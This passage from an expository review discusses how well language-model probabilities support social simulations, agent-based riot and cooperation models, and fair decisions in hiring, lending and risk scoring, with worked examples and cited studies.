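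Some tests of validity are also too easy to pass. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) examines studies that accept a simulation if its effect is within some margin of the human effect. Suppose an advertisement raises support for a policy by 2 percentage points, and the researcher accepts any simulated effect within 5 points of the human one. If the measurements are precise enough, a simulation in which nobody responds to the advertisement also passes. The paper therefore recommends checking, before running the simulation, whether an effect of zero would pass.

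Anthis and colleagues defend simulation as a research method but accept that models produce too little variety and may not generalise. They think both problems can be solved, and propose testing models on data collected after the models were trained and publishing the predictions in advance.

Their best evidence is a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. After adjusting for measurement error, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 91% for GPT-4 and 84% for laypeople. Anthis and colleagues point out that the study doesn't report how GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict, which would be the most useful for science.

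Correlation also doesn't measure whether predicted effects are the right size. If a model predicted every effect at 39% of its true size, the correlation would still be perfect. That figure is realistic, because *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites a finding that unadjusted model outputs recovered 39% of the effect in data from the website Upworthy. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models reproduced several patterns in how people update their beliefs, but concluded that estimating effect sizes still requires human data.

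The defence is therefore strongest for the modest uses that Anthis and colleagues recommend now, namely exploratory work and pilot studies that help to plan a study with people. Even a pilot study needs the right spread, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

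people in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers. For a difference of 0.3 on a five-point scale and a standard deviation of 1.2, that is about 250 people. If simulated respondents vary only half as much as real ones, the formula gives 63, and a study of that size has only a 29% chance of detecting the difference.

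## Simulated societies of interacting agents

In a market, a strike or a riot, unlike in most surveys, people see what others do, and one person's action changes the probability of the next person's. Researchers study such processes with agent-based models, programs in which many simulated individuals repeatedly act and observe each other. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, compare this to modelling a flock of starlings one bird at a time. The flock has no leader, and its shape comes from each bird's reactions to its neighbours.

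In older agent-based models, the researcher writes rules for how agents react. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, people move away once the share of neighbours from another group passes a threshold. Critics complained that such rules were too simple and often came from the modeller's intuition. A language model can replace them. The program gives the model a description of a character, the character's memories and the current situation, and prompts it for the character's next action. The character's readiness to join a strike, for instance, then depends on the model's token probabilities instead of a number the researcher chose.

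People who build these simulations often use "calibrate" to mean adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits data, rather than matching probabilities to frequencies. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) does both. It estimates the parameters of a simulated financial market from observations, then checks over repeated tests whether the uncertainty in those estimates matches how often they are wrong. A modeller could adjust the parameters until exactly the right share of workers strikes and still give every worker the wrong probability of striking. According to Larooij and Törnberg, nearly all studies that use language models do little of either kind of calibration. They use an existing model unchanged and reword the prompts, mostly to make the agents more believable.

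### One rioter in a hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much a group's behaviour can depend on small differences between its members. He imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

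In general, if $r(t)$ is the share of the crowd rioting at step *t*, and $F(x)$ is the share of people whose thresholds are at most *x*, then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

The riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. The table applies this rule to four crowds of 100.

| Thresholds | Average threshold | Final number of rioters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, … 99 | 49.50 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
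| 49.5 for everyone | 49.50 | 0 |
| 1 for everyone | 1 | 0 |

The second crowd differs from the first by one person, whose threshold is 2 instead of 1. As a result, nobody joins in after the first window breaks. The total variation distance between the two sets of thresholds is 0.01, which would be an excellent match by most tests of population calibration. Granovetter notes that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker.

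A simulator produces the third crowd if it gives everyone the typical person's threshold. The average threshold is exactly right, but there is no riot because nobody will start one. The last crowd comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Its members are far more willing to riot than those of the first crowd, but they would all wait for somebody else to start.

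Even perfect probabilities don't reliably reproduce Granovetter's first crowd. Suppose a simulator draws each person's threshold independently and gives every value from 0 to 99 its correct probability of 1%. Nobody has a threshold of 0 in 37% of the simulated crowds ($0.99^{100}$), so nothing happens. All 100 people riot in only 2.7% of them ($1.01^{100}/101$). These are the right frequencies for crowds that form at random from such a population, but a researcher who ran the simulator once would learn very little.

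Most of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed nevertheless rely on a single run, probably in part because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run with 100 agents, each taking part in ten interactions at each of 100 steps, cost about $5 at OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would have cost $5,000.

Granovetter's people follow their thresholds without fail. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this rule with a probability of rioting,

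$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{m(T-L)}}$$

where *T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the percentage of the crowd already rioting, and *m* controls how strictly people follow their thresholds. This is the softmax function for two options, with $1/m$ as the temperature. With *m* at 0.2, someone with a threshold of 10 has a 12% chance of rioting alone.

Each simulated crowd had 100 people, whose thresholds followed a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds strictly, the riot reached nearly everyone in 25% of the crowds and failed in the rest. With *m* at 0.2, practically every crowd rioted within about 25 steps, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was met, which allowed the riot to keep spreading. The effect was much weaker in crowds of ten.

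If real people behave in this slightly random way, a simulator that always picks each person's most likely action will predict that three-quarters of these riots fail, when almost none do. Greedy decoding picks actions this way, and a model with severe mode collapse comes close. But Granovetter didn't test his model on real riots, so the example shows that a society can be this sensitive to errors about individuals, not that most are.

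### Uniform agents and biased agents

Experiments with simulated agents show the same sensitivity. *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds* (2026) simulated a network of 11 agents, four of whom started out taking a certain action. When the agents had different thresholds, all 11 had adopted the action permanently by step 30. When every agent had the average thresholds instead, with the same network and initial opinions, the action never spread beyond the original four. These agents follow equations, so only the loss of variety in their thresholds can explain the change.

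Language models can also have biases that change how a simulated society behaves. When people trade in experimental asset markets, prices often rise far above what the asset is worth and then crash. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models into such markets, and prices typically settled near the asset's fundamental value. Most of the models also forecast prices more accurately than human traders do. That accuracy would be useful in an investment adviser, but a regulator could not use these simulated markets to test a rule against bubbles, because bubbles would seldom form.

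A much smaller change than replacing people with models, such as reformatting a prompt, can also matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player earned 0. The prompt described each player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

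When GPT-5.2 simulated the players, those described in a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those described in a paragraph. Both versions are supposed to describe the same kind of person, so at least one of the two cooperation rates must differ from the true rate for such people by 38 points or more. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who used only the DeepSeek model would have concluded that format doesn't matter.

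Some details have less effect. Changing how the prompt presented the history of the game usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points. In a second simulation, 100 agents played social media users with fixed opinions on AI regulation, posting and replying to each other. The length of the agents' memory did not significantly affect how far they kept to their own side.

Even if a simulation gets every agent's cooperation rate right, it can still misrepresent how agents influence each other. *Bias Cascade* (2026) shows this with a two-person example. Two people each choose 0 or 1 in two rounds, always with a probability of 50%. If the second person can't see the first one's choice, he repeats his own in the second round. If he can see it, a real person copies it, while the simulated person does the opposite. The simulation passes any test applied to one person at a time, because every individual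 probability is still 50%. But if the first person never changes her mind and the initial choices are independent, revealing her choice raises agreement from 50% to 100% among real people and lowers it to 0% in the simulation.

The simulator therefore has to give the right probability for each action *given what the agent has just seen others do*. Some evidence suggests that models get these probabilities wrong. Larooij and Törnberg cite Yang and colleagues' simulation of the discussion site Reddit, in which early likes and dislikes influenced later reactions more strongly than they do among people. In Granovetter's terms, these agents' thresholds are too low. A survey that questions each simulated person separately can't detect this error.

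### Treating a simulation as an estimate

Researchers usually report the results of such a simulation as if they had measured them. If 15 of 25 agents cooperate, they report a cooperation rate of 60%. A position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard*, argues that this is a mistake. It regards a simulation as a way of drawing approximate samples from

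$$p(\theta \mid E, c)$$

Here $\theta$ is the hidden parameters of the population, such as the share of agents who tend to cooperate, *E* is the environment and *c* is the prompt configuration. On this view, the 60% is an estimate of $\theta$ that depends on both the prompt and the environment, and researchers should report its uncertainty as they would for any statistical estimate.

The paper supports this with small experiments on a stylised population of 25 agents whose true mixture of strategies is known. The total variation distance between the observed and true mixtures was 0.21 after one round and 0.008 after 100, as one would expect when random errors average out. When the temperature was raised from 1 to 3, the results still converged, but on the wrong mixture, and the distance rose from 0.008 to 0.057.

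The softmax explains the error. If 60% of actions should be cooperative, a temperature of 3 changes this to

$$\frac{0.6^{1/3}}{0.6^{1/3}+0.4^{1/3}} \approx 53\%$$

As with the simulated machine that failed too rarely, more runs can't correct this.

A method called simulation-based calibration can catch this kind of error. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) uses it to check a method for estimating parameters, and its steps are easy to follow for the share of cooperators:

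1. Draw a "true" share at random from the prior, the range of values considered plausible at the start.
2. Simulate a population with that share.
3. Estimate the share from the simulated actions alone, and draw nine samples from the resulting posterior.
4. Count how many of the nine samples are below the true share.

The count ranges from 0 to 9, and over many repetitions a calibrated method produces all ten values equally often. An overconfident method's samples are too close together, so the true share often lies outside all of them, and 0 and 9 come up too often. A chi-square statistic measures how uneven the counts are. If all ten values are equally likely, it exceeds 16.92 only 5% of the time. In the position paper's experiments, it was between 5.2 and 9.9 when the calibration was correct and between 1,571 and 1,727 when the temperature was wrong.

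The paper proposes that researchers who publish multi-agent simulations report a summary of the whole posterior, how far the results depend on the prior, the outcome of a simulation-based calibration check, and whether the observations could distinguish between different parameter values (identifiability).

These requirements would be useful, but they leave open the hardest problem, which is whether the simulated society resembles a real one. Only human data can show that. Simulation-based calibration can show that a researcher is drawing the right conclusions about the simulated society. But the "true" population in step 2 comes from the simulator, so the method could recover the simulator's parameters perfectly and pass the test even if simulated people do the opposite of what they see and real people copy it. The temperature experiment also has an advantage that social scientists lack,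 because the correct mixture was known and a temperature of 1 reproduced it. When a post-trained model imitates people, its probabilities at a temperature of 1 may already be far from human ones.

### Judging a society by its collective patterns

Many modellers would reply that a simulated society doesn't need accurate individuals. Schelling's model showed that segregation can arise among people who would accept a mixed neighbourhood, even though its households are crude and it doesn't reproduce any particular city. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) defend a careful version of this view in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. They argue that the main purpose of social simulation is to explain patterns and suggest hypotheses, and that collective patterns can hold despite considerable errors about individuals. They cite a version of Schelling's model with language-model agents in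 which segregation emerged even though the agents were fairly alike.

Wu and colleagues also recommend that researchers claim only qualitative patterns in collective behaviour when a model's averages are right but its agents vary too little. In one of their examples, people and GPT-4 played a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as the human ones did, but it chose other numbers much less often. Wu and colleagues would accept this as evidence about the general pattern, but not about how many people choose each number.

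This is sensible advice for a question like Schelling's, but it doesn't cover the riot, where losing the variety among agents changes the pattern itself from a full riot to none. Wu and colleagues recognise that tipping points and similar effects require varied agents. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, nine were about such effects, and only four of those compared both the average and the spread of behaviour with real evidence.

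A simulator can also match a collective pattern for the wrong reasons. Larooij and Törnberg note that several mechanisms can explain the same pattern, and a new policy may affect each one differently. Everyone riots in Granovetter's first crowd, and everyone would also riot in a crowd of 100 people who all have a threshold of 0. Now suppose the police detain one person with a threshold of 0 beforehand. In the first crowd nobody riots, while in the second the other 99 still do. If the real crowd were the first one, a simulator that gave everyone a threshold of 0 would match the original riot perfectly but lead the police to reject a policy that works.

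In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), agents played a repeated game on a network, each choosing whether to cooperate with its neighbours. Agents that ran on Llama 4 reproduced the main trend among human players, whose cooperation fell at first and then levelled off. But the agents reacted to their neighbours differently from the human players, and they didn't reproduce the variety of individual behaviour. Other families of models produced markedly different levels of cooperation. Someone who tries enough models may find one that fits the human curve, so a single matching curve is weak evidence that the agents behave like people.

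A familiar pattern is even weaker evidence when the simulation uses language models. Larooij and Törnberg point out that the training text includes the scientific literature, so a model may reproduce an echo chamber or a herd effect because that literature describes one. Of the 35 studies they reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective judgments of whether the simulation seemed realistic, and in some cases a language model made the judgment.

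A stricter test requires a simulator to match several collective patterns at once. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes this approach, called pattern-oriented modelling, in which a model has to match observations at different levels and over different periods. It would easily distinguish the two crowds, because the riot takes 100 steps to reach everyone in the first and only one step in the second. A researcher who knew how fast the real riot grew could reject the wrong simulator before testing any policy on it. The approach is harder to apply to language models. If a simulator with explicit rules doesn't match the observations, a researcher can rewrite the rule at fault, but it is hard to find the corresponding rule among a network's billions of parameters.

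Researchers should choose which patterns to check according to the simulation's purpose. For a simulation of how a social media algorithm affects its users, Larooij and Törnberg recommend checking behaviour, such as how people's sharing changes with what they see. A realistic writing style is poor evidence that such a simulation is accurate. For the riot, researchers would check how often people join when they see one, ten or fifty others rioting. These frequencies are conditional probabilities of individual actions, so a researcher who wants to use a simulated society to predict the effect of a new policy still has to calibrate its members.

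## Fairness of decisions made from model probabilities

A simulation with wrong probabilities misleads the researcher who relies on it. When a model's probabilities determine which restaurant a tourist visits or which applicant gets an interview, they also affect people who have never used the model.

### A thousand users and a hundred restaurants

Lovering and colleagues imagine a city with hundreds of equally good restaurants and a model that always recommends the same one, possibly just because of its name. No user gets bad advice, but the other restaurants get no customers from the model's recommendations. The table shows what happens if 1,000 users each ask for one recommendation in a city with 100 equally good restaurants.

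| Model | Visits to the favourite | Visits to each other restaurant | Restaurants with no visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every restaurant 1% | about 10 | about 10 | almost always 0 |
| Gives one restaurant 95% | about 950 | 0 or 1, usually | about 60 |
| Always picks the same one | 1,000 | 0 | 99 |

Users may lose out too, once the favourite runs out of tables.

Real recommendations are also concentrated. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) audited the restaurant recommendations of five models in 304 American neighbourhoods. Even when choosing from a fixed list of real venues, the models left out 41.5% of them, and nearly a fifth were left out by all five. If each model had left out 41.5% at random, only about 1% would have been left out by all five, so the models evidently favour many of the same places. Some of these omissions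 may be deserved, since real restaurants aren't equally good. The favoured places also aren't necessarily the biggest businesses. In a simulation of the resulting demand, visits and revenue moved from chains and quick-service restaurants to independent and full-service ones.

*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) found similar repetition for brands. For 204 of 250 queries, at least one tracked brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers.

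### Lotteries and the better claimant

Equally good restaurants can share customers without making anyone worse off, but what fairness requires is less clear when one claimant is slightly better than another. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) defends lotteries for such cases, drawing on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that she get it. Suppose two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney. A fixed rule overrides one patient's claim, while a lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome adds that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim can hardly deserve none. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims have better odds.

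The obvious alternative is to always give the kidney to the patient who will benefit most. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery would be very unfair if a very weak claim beat a very strong one. The table compares the two policies for three pairs of patients, with lottery odds proportional to each patient's chance of surviving if they get the kidney.

| Chances of survival | Survival if the stronger claim always wins | Survival with a weighted lottery |
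|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 51% | 50% |
| 75% and 25% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 99% and 1% | 99% | 98% |

For the first pair, the lottery loses about one life per hundred kidneys and gives the weaker claimant almost an even chance. For the last pair, the average loss is the same, but it comes from the rare draws that give the kidney to someone it almost certainly can't save. The loss is highest in between, where the lottery often picks a patient who is much less likely to survive. The reply is therefore convincing for the second and third pairs but weak for the first.

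Jain and colleagues accept Hooker's point and propose a partial lottery. The strongest claimants get the resource outright, the weakest get nothing, and a weighted lottery decides among those near the cutoff. They tried this on Swiss data about unemployed people, aiming to give places in support programmes to those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. When the places went to the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of those chosen stayed unemployed that long. Allocating half of the places by lottery lowered this share by about 0.8 percentage points.

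The loss is small partly because the predictions near the cutoff were uncertain. The principle that "the better claimant should always win" assumes the decision-maker knows who that is, but a difference between 51% and 49% may be smaller than the error in the estimates.

The case for lotteries is stronger when many employers rank applicants the same way. Jain and colleagues note that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tools. Suppose five employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If all five use the same ranking, 75% of the applicants get no interview anywhere. With five independent lotteries at equal odds, that share is $0.75^5$, or about 24%. A tiny difference in score might justify losing one interview, but it is a poor reason for losing all five. Jain and colleagues don't recommend lotteries everywhere. Random criminal verdicts would be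 unfair, because a court has to judge each defendant on the evidence rather than compare defendants' claims.

Calibrated probabilities don't make a language model's samples a fair lottery. Suppose a model has to name the stronger of two applicants, Alice and Bob, and is rightly 95% sure that Alice is slightly stronger. Sampling the model's answer would give Bob a 5% chance, but a lottery weighted by the strength of each applicant's claim would give him almost 50%, because their claims are nearly equal. If the model scores the applicants reasonably well, an employer can use the scores to set the odds for the second lottery, publish those odds, and draw the winner with a random number generator.

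### Order and names in hiring

Tests of hiring decisions suggest that many models choose between similar applicants for irrelevant reasons. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reported that GPT-4 often gave a candidate a probability near 0% or 100% in prompts designed to produce 50%, and that reordering the candidates changed these probabilities substantially.

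The order of the résumés still affects which one a model chooses. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs, adding and removing qualifications so that they knew which of two résumés was stronger. All four models they tested chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. If an employer shuffles the applicants, this bias works like an unweighted lottery, giving everyone the same chance but partly ignoring their qualifications. If the employer lists them alphabetically, the bias puts the same people at a disadvantage every time.

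The evidence about names is less consistent. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests used names that signalled race and sex. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in these rankings, but the study was too small to establish that the two effects differ.

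Other studies do find a preference. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women when judging Japanese résumés, even when the prompt told them to disregard name and gender. It describes this as the same pattern that *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) had found in Western hiring. In that earlier experiment, 22 models each chose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then chose again with the names swapped.

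The form of the question may explain part of the disagreement. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven of nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons when the prompt allowed ties. When the models had to choose, they mostly took whichever candidate came first, and one ethnic comparison produced a selection ratio of 0.39. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but this disparity disappeared once ties were allowed. An employer with one vacancy has to choose someone, however, so a test that allows ties may miss a slight preference that would decide who is hired.

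A model can also treat individuals arbitrarily even when the average effect is zero. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes. But when they removed the same two qualifications from identical résumés, GPT-OSS-120B scored "Pooja Nadar" at 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 78. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction.

The most likely answer can hide a bias that the probabilities reveal. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) audited "System One" decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. One of them, Jev, already scores job candidates. On questions that gave too little information for an answer, Jev chose "can't answer" 99.5% of the time, so it seemed almost free of bias. But when one question asked whether a judge or a line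 cook spoke proper English, Jev assigned a probability of 64% to "can't answer", 36% to the judge and 0% to the cook. Software that takes the most likely answer would treat the two people alike, while a simulator that samples from these probabilities would name the judge in about 36 of 100 runs and never the cook.

### What a fair risk score has to match

Lenders, hospitals and courts often want the probability itself. Calibration over the whole population isn't enough for them, because scores that are too high for one group and too low for another can cancel out. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, give the stricter condition, calibration within groups. If *Y* is 1 when the event happens, *G* is a person's group and *R* the score, then for every group *g* and score *r*,

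$$P(Y=1 \mid G=g,\ R=r) = r$$

Among people with a score of 30%, the event should then happen to 30% of the women and 30% of the men.

Even this can hide large errors. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk of default at 50%, and each cell in this table of actual default rates represents the same number of people.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 30% | 70% |
| 40 and over | 70% | 30% |

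The score is calibrated for women, men, the young and the old, but it is wrong by 20 percentage points for every person in the table. Multicalibration requires calibration, within a small tolerance, on every subgroup in a chosen collection, which could include young women. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced the idea, proves that some predictor can always achieve this for large subgroups, but the guarantee covers only subgroups in the collection. The predictor need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of those subgroups.

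### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

Equal treatment could also mean that a lender makes mistakes equally often in each group. Suppose the lender flags some applicants as likely to default. The precision is the share of flagged people who do default, the miss rate is the share of defaulters without a flag, and the false positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers with one. If *p* is the group's base rate, the share of its members who default, these quantities satisfy

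$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{miss rate})$$

The table uses a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% for two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters with a flag | 400 | 160 |
| All people with a flag | 500 | 200 |
| Reliable borrowers with a flag | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
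| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

If the flag stands for a score of 80%, it is calibrated in both groups, but a borrower who would repay is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 5% at the same precision, the lender could flag only 125 of its members, 100 of them defaulters, and would miss 80% of the defaulters instead of 20%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect classifier can't have equal precision, false positive rates and miss rates across groups whose base rates differ.

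*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for graded scores. Let *x* be the average score of people who repay and *y* the average score of people who default. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p$$

If *x* and *y* must be the same in both groups, then for the base rates in the table, the equation becomes $x+y=1$ for the first group and $4x+y=1$ for the second. The only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which means perfect prediction. No score can meet all the conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

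This conflict was behind a well-known dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, journalists at ProPublica examined 7,214 defendants in Florida. Among those who didn't reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied, also correctly, that similar proportions of both groups reoffended among those labelled high-risk.

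Turning calibrated scores into yes-or-no decisions can remove even the equal precision that Northpointe defended, because people above the cutoff may have higher average scores in one group than in the other. When *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applied a cutoff to calibrated COMPAS scores, precision was 66.1% for white defendants and 68.1% for Black defendants.

Equal base rates don't guarantee equal outcomes either. Suppose 30% of the applicants in each of two groups would do well in a job. A model has enough information about the first group to give half of them a 10% chance of doing well and the other half 50%, but it gives everyone in the second group 30%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, yet an employer who interviews only applicants scoring above 40% will interview half of the first group and nobody from the second. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*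 (2023) makes the general point that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to receive less extreme scores and to be under-represented among the people selected as a result.

### Language models as risk scorers

The impossibility results apply to calibrated scores, but many language models give poorly calibrated ones. In 2024, Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models on American census data. In the main task, a model read ten facts about a person and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Token probabilities ranked people well but were badly calibrated, too close to 50% in base models and too extreme in instruction-tuned ones. GPT-4o mini's calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.05 when the researchers asked it to write a probability instead. A simple logistic regression, trained on 1.5 million people, had an error of 0.03.

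Two instruction-tuned models also failed the test of calibration within groups. Among people with the same actual probability of a high income, Black people's scores were on average 17 percentage points lower than Asian people's in Mixtral 8x22B and 13 points lower in Yi 34B. A landlord who used Mixtral 8x22B with a cutoff of 50% might accept an Asian applicant with a score of 60% and reject a Black applicant who was just as likely to have a high income but had a score of 43%. The other models had smaller gaps, and some base models overestimated Black people's incomes instead.

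A larger study, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025), suggests that these errors don't follow one pattern. It covered 316 tasks from 31 datasets on subjects including finance and medicine. On the datasets' main tasks, the median calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. On many of these tasks, a model's scores were consistently too high or too low, even when it ranked people well. The dataset a task came from explained only 19% of the variation in how well GPT-4o mini ranked people, so a model that predicts one outcome well may predict another poorly for the same people.

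The newer decision models seem to have a similar weakness. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation on 37 datasets in which the probabilities ranked cases well but were unsuitable for use with a fixed cutoff. Roy and colleagues found the cutoff score, out of 100, that best matched each model's own decisions to shortlist or reject applicants, and these cutoffs ranged from 53 to 73. An applicant with a score of 60 would therefore pass with one model and fail with another, which matters to any employer who changes models.

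### Describing an unequal world and deciding in it

In the cases discussed so far, accurate frequencies have been desirable in themselves. It is less clear that a model should reproduce a frequency that results from injustice, such as the sex ratio of an occupation that has long kept women out.

A simulator that describes the world should usually give calibrated probabilities. Suppose a town has equal numbers of electricians, who earn $50,000, and care workers, who earn $30,000. Nine in ten electricians are men and nine in ten care workers are women, so men earn $48,000 on average and women $32,000. If a well-meaning developer makes both occupations half female in the simulation, the average becomes $40,000 for each sex and the pay gap disappears. A researcher couldn't use this simulation to study the gap or to test a policy for closing it. Misrepresenting groups in a simulated survey does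 the same kind of damage. However, the developer should take the ratio of men to women in each occupation from employment statistics, not from how often writers mention male electricians.

In decisions about individuals, however, the fact that most electricians are men is no reason to prefer a man over an equally qualified woman. Suppose women hold 10% of the jobs in a trade, 10% of the jobs change hands each year regardless of the holder's sex, and every vacancy attracts one man and one equally qualified woman.

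| How a model fills vacancies | Women's share after ten years |
|---|---|
| Always picks the more common sex | 3.5% |
| Picks a woman as often as women now hold the job | 10% |
| Gives both applicants an equal chance | 36% |

A model that always picks the most likely outcome makes the imbalance in the workforce worse. If it instead samples from the true frequencies, it is perfectly calibrated to the workforce but maintains the current imbalance indefinitely.

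These frequencies do influence models' choices. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and had them choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". The woman got the interview in 1.4% to 87.3% of cases, depending on the model, with lower rates in occupations dominated by men. The researchers then adjusted each model's cutoff so that women got exactly half of the interviews overall. Even then, large differences between occupations remained. By a standard index of segregation, 21% to 38% of the women would have had to change occupation to match the men's distribution.

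The same model may be used both to predict people's decisions and to make decisions, and a small change of prompt can switch it from one task to the other. A sociologist might ask which applicant a prejudiced recruiter *would* call, and the answer should reflect that prejudice, whereas an employer who asks which applicant to call needs an answer without it. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi had Llama 3.1 answer as Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century advocate of women's rights, it chose the woman more than 95% of the time, compared with 41% without a character. The higher rate may be a fair prediction of Wollstonecraft's choices, but it is not a sound basis for hiring.

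Using group frequencies to judge individuals is sometimes defensible. In medicine, a patient's sex can be evidence about their risk of a disease, and ignoring it may lead to worse care. But better average accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses such evidence properly. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) found that models predicted clinical risk better when given patients' demographics. Yet when the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B only a patient's gender, its outputs were inconsistent about whether women or men had the lower risk.

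Decisions based on accurate evidence can also perpetuate an injustice. If a hospital gives scarce treatment to the patients with the longest life expectancy, people who could never afford a doctor will often lose out, and a perfectly calibrated score will rank them lower because their health really is worse. Jain and colleagues call this patterned inequality, since each refusal weakens the person's position in the next decision. Calibration within groups prevents a narrower wrong, in which a model overstates or understates the risk of everyone in a group. The hospital still has to decide whether life expectancy should determine who gets treated.

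## Ways to obtain the right probabilities and what they cost

After someone decides which probabilities a simulation needs, the model still has to produce outcomes at those frequencies. Methods for doing this differ in what they require and in which choices they can affect.

| Method | What it needs | What it can fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out the probabilities and draw with a program | Outcomes the model can list | Choices that someone has marked as random | A new request when the situation changes |
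| Vary the wording of the prompt | Many calls | Some of the lost variety | Odds that may still be wrong |
| Have the model invent a random string | Reliable arithmetic | Choices with known odds | A long calculation for each draw |
| Have the model accept or reject proposals | A program that makes random proposals | Simple choices with known odds | Rejected proposals |
| Fine-tune on random draws | Access to the model's weights | Known odds and, in part, free text | Worse arithmetic in many models |
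| Reward calibrated answers | Questions with an answer key | Confidence in answers | Training that needn't help random choices |
| Bring back some of the base model | The base model's weights | Variety in free text | Weaker instruction-following |

### Drawing from a reported distribution

For a choice with few outcomes, a program can use the model's reported distribution in four steps:

1. Stop the simulation at the choice and ask the model for every possible outcome and its probability.
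2. Check that the probabilities add up to one, and rescale them if they don't.
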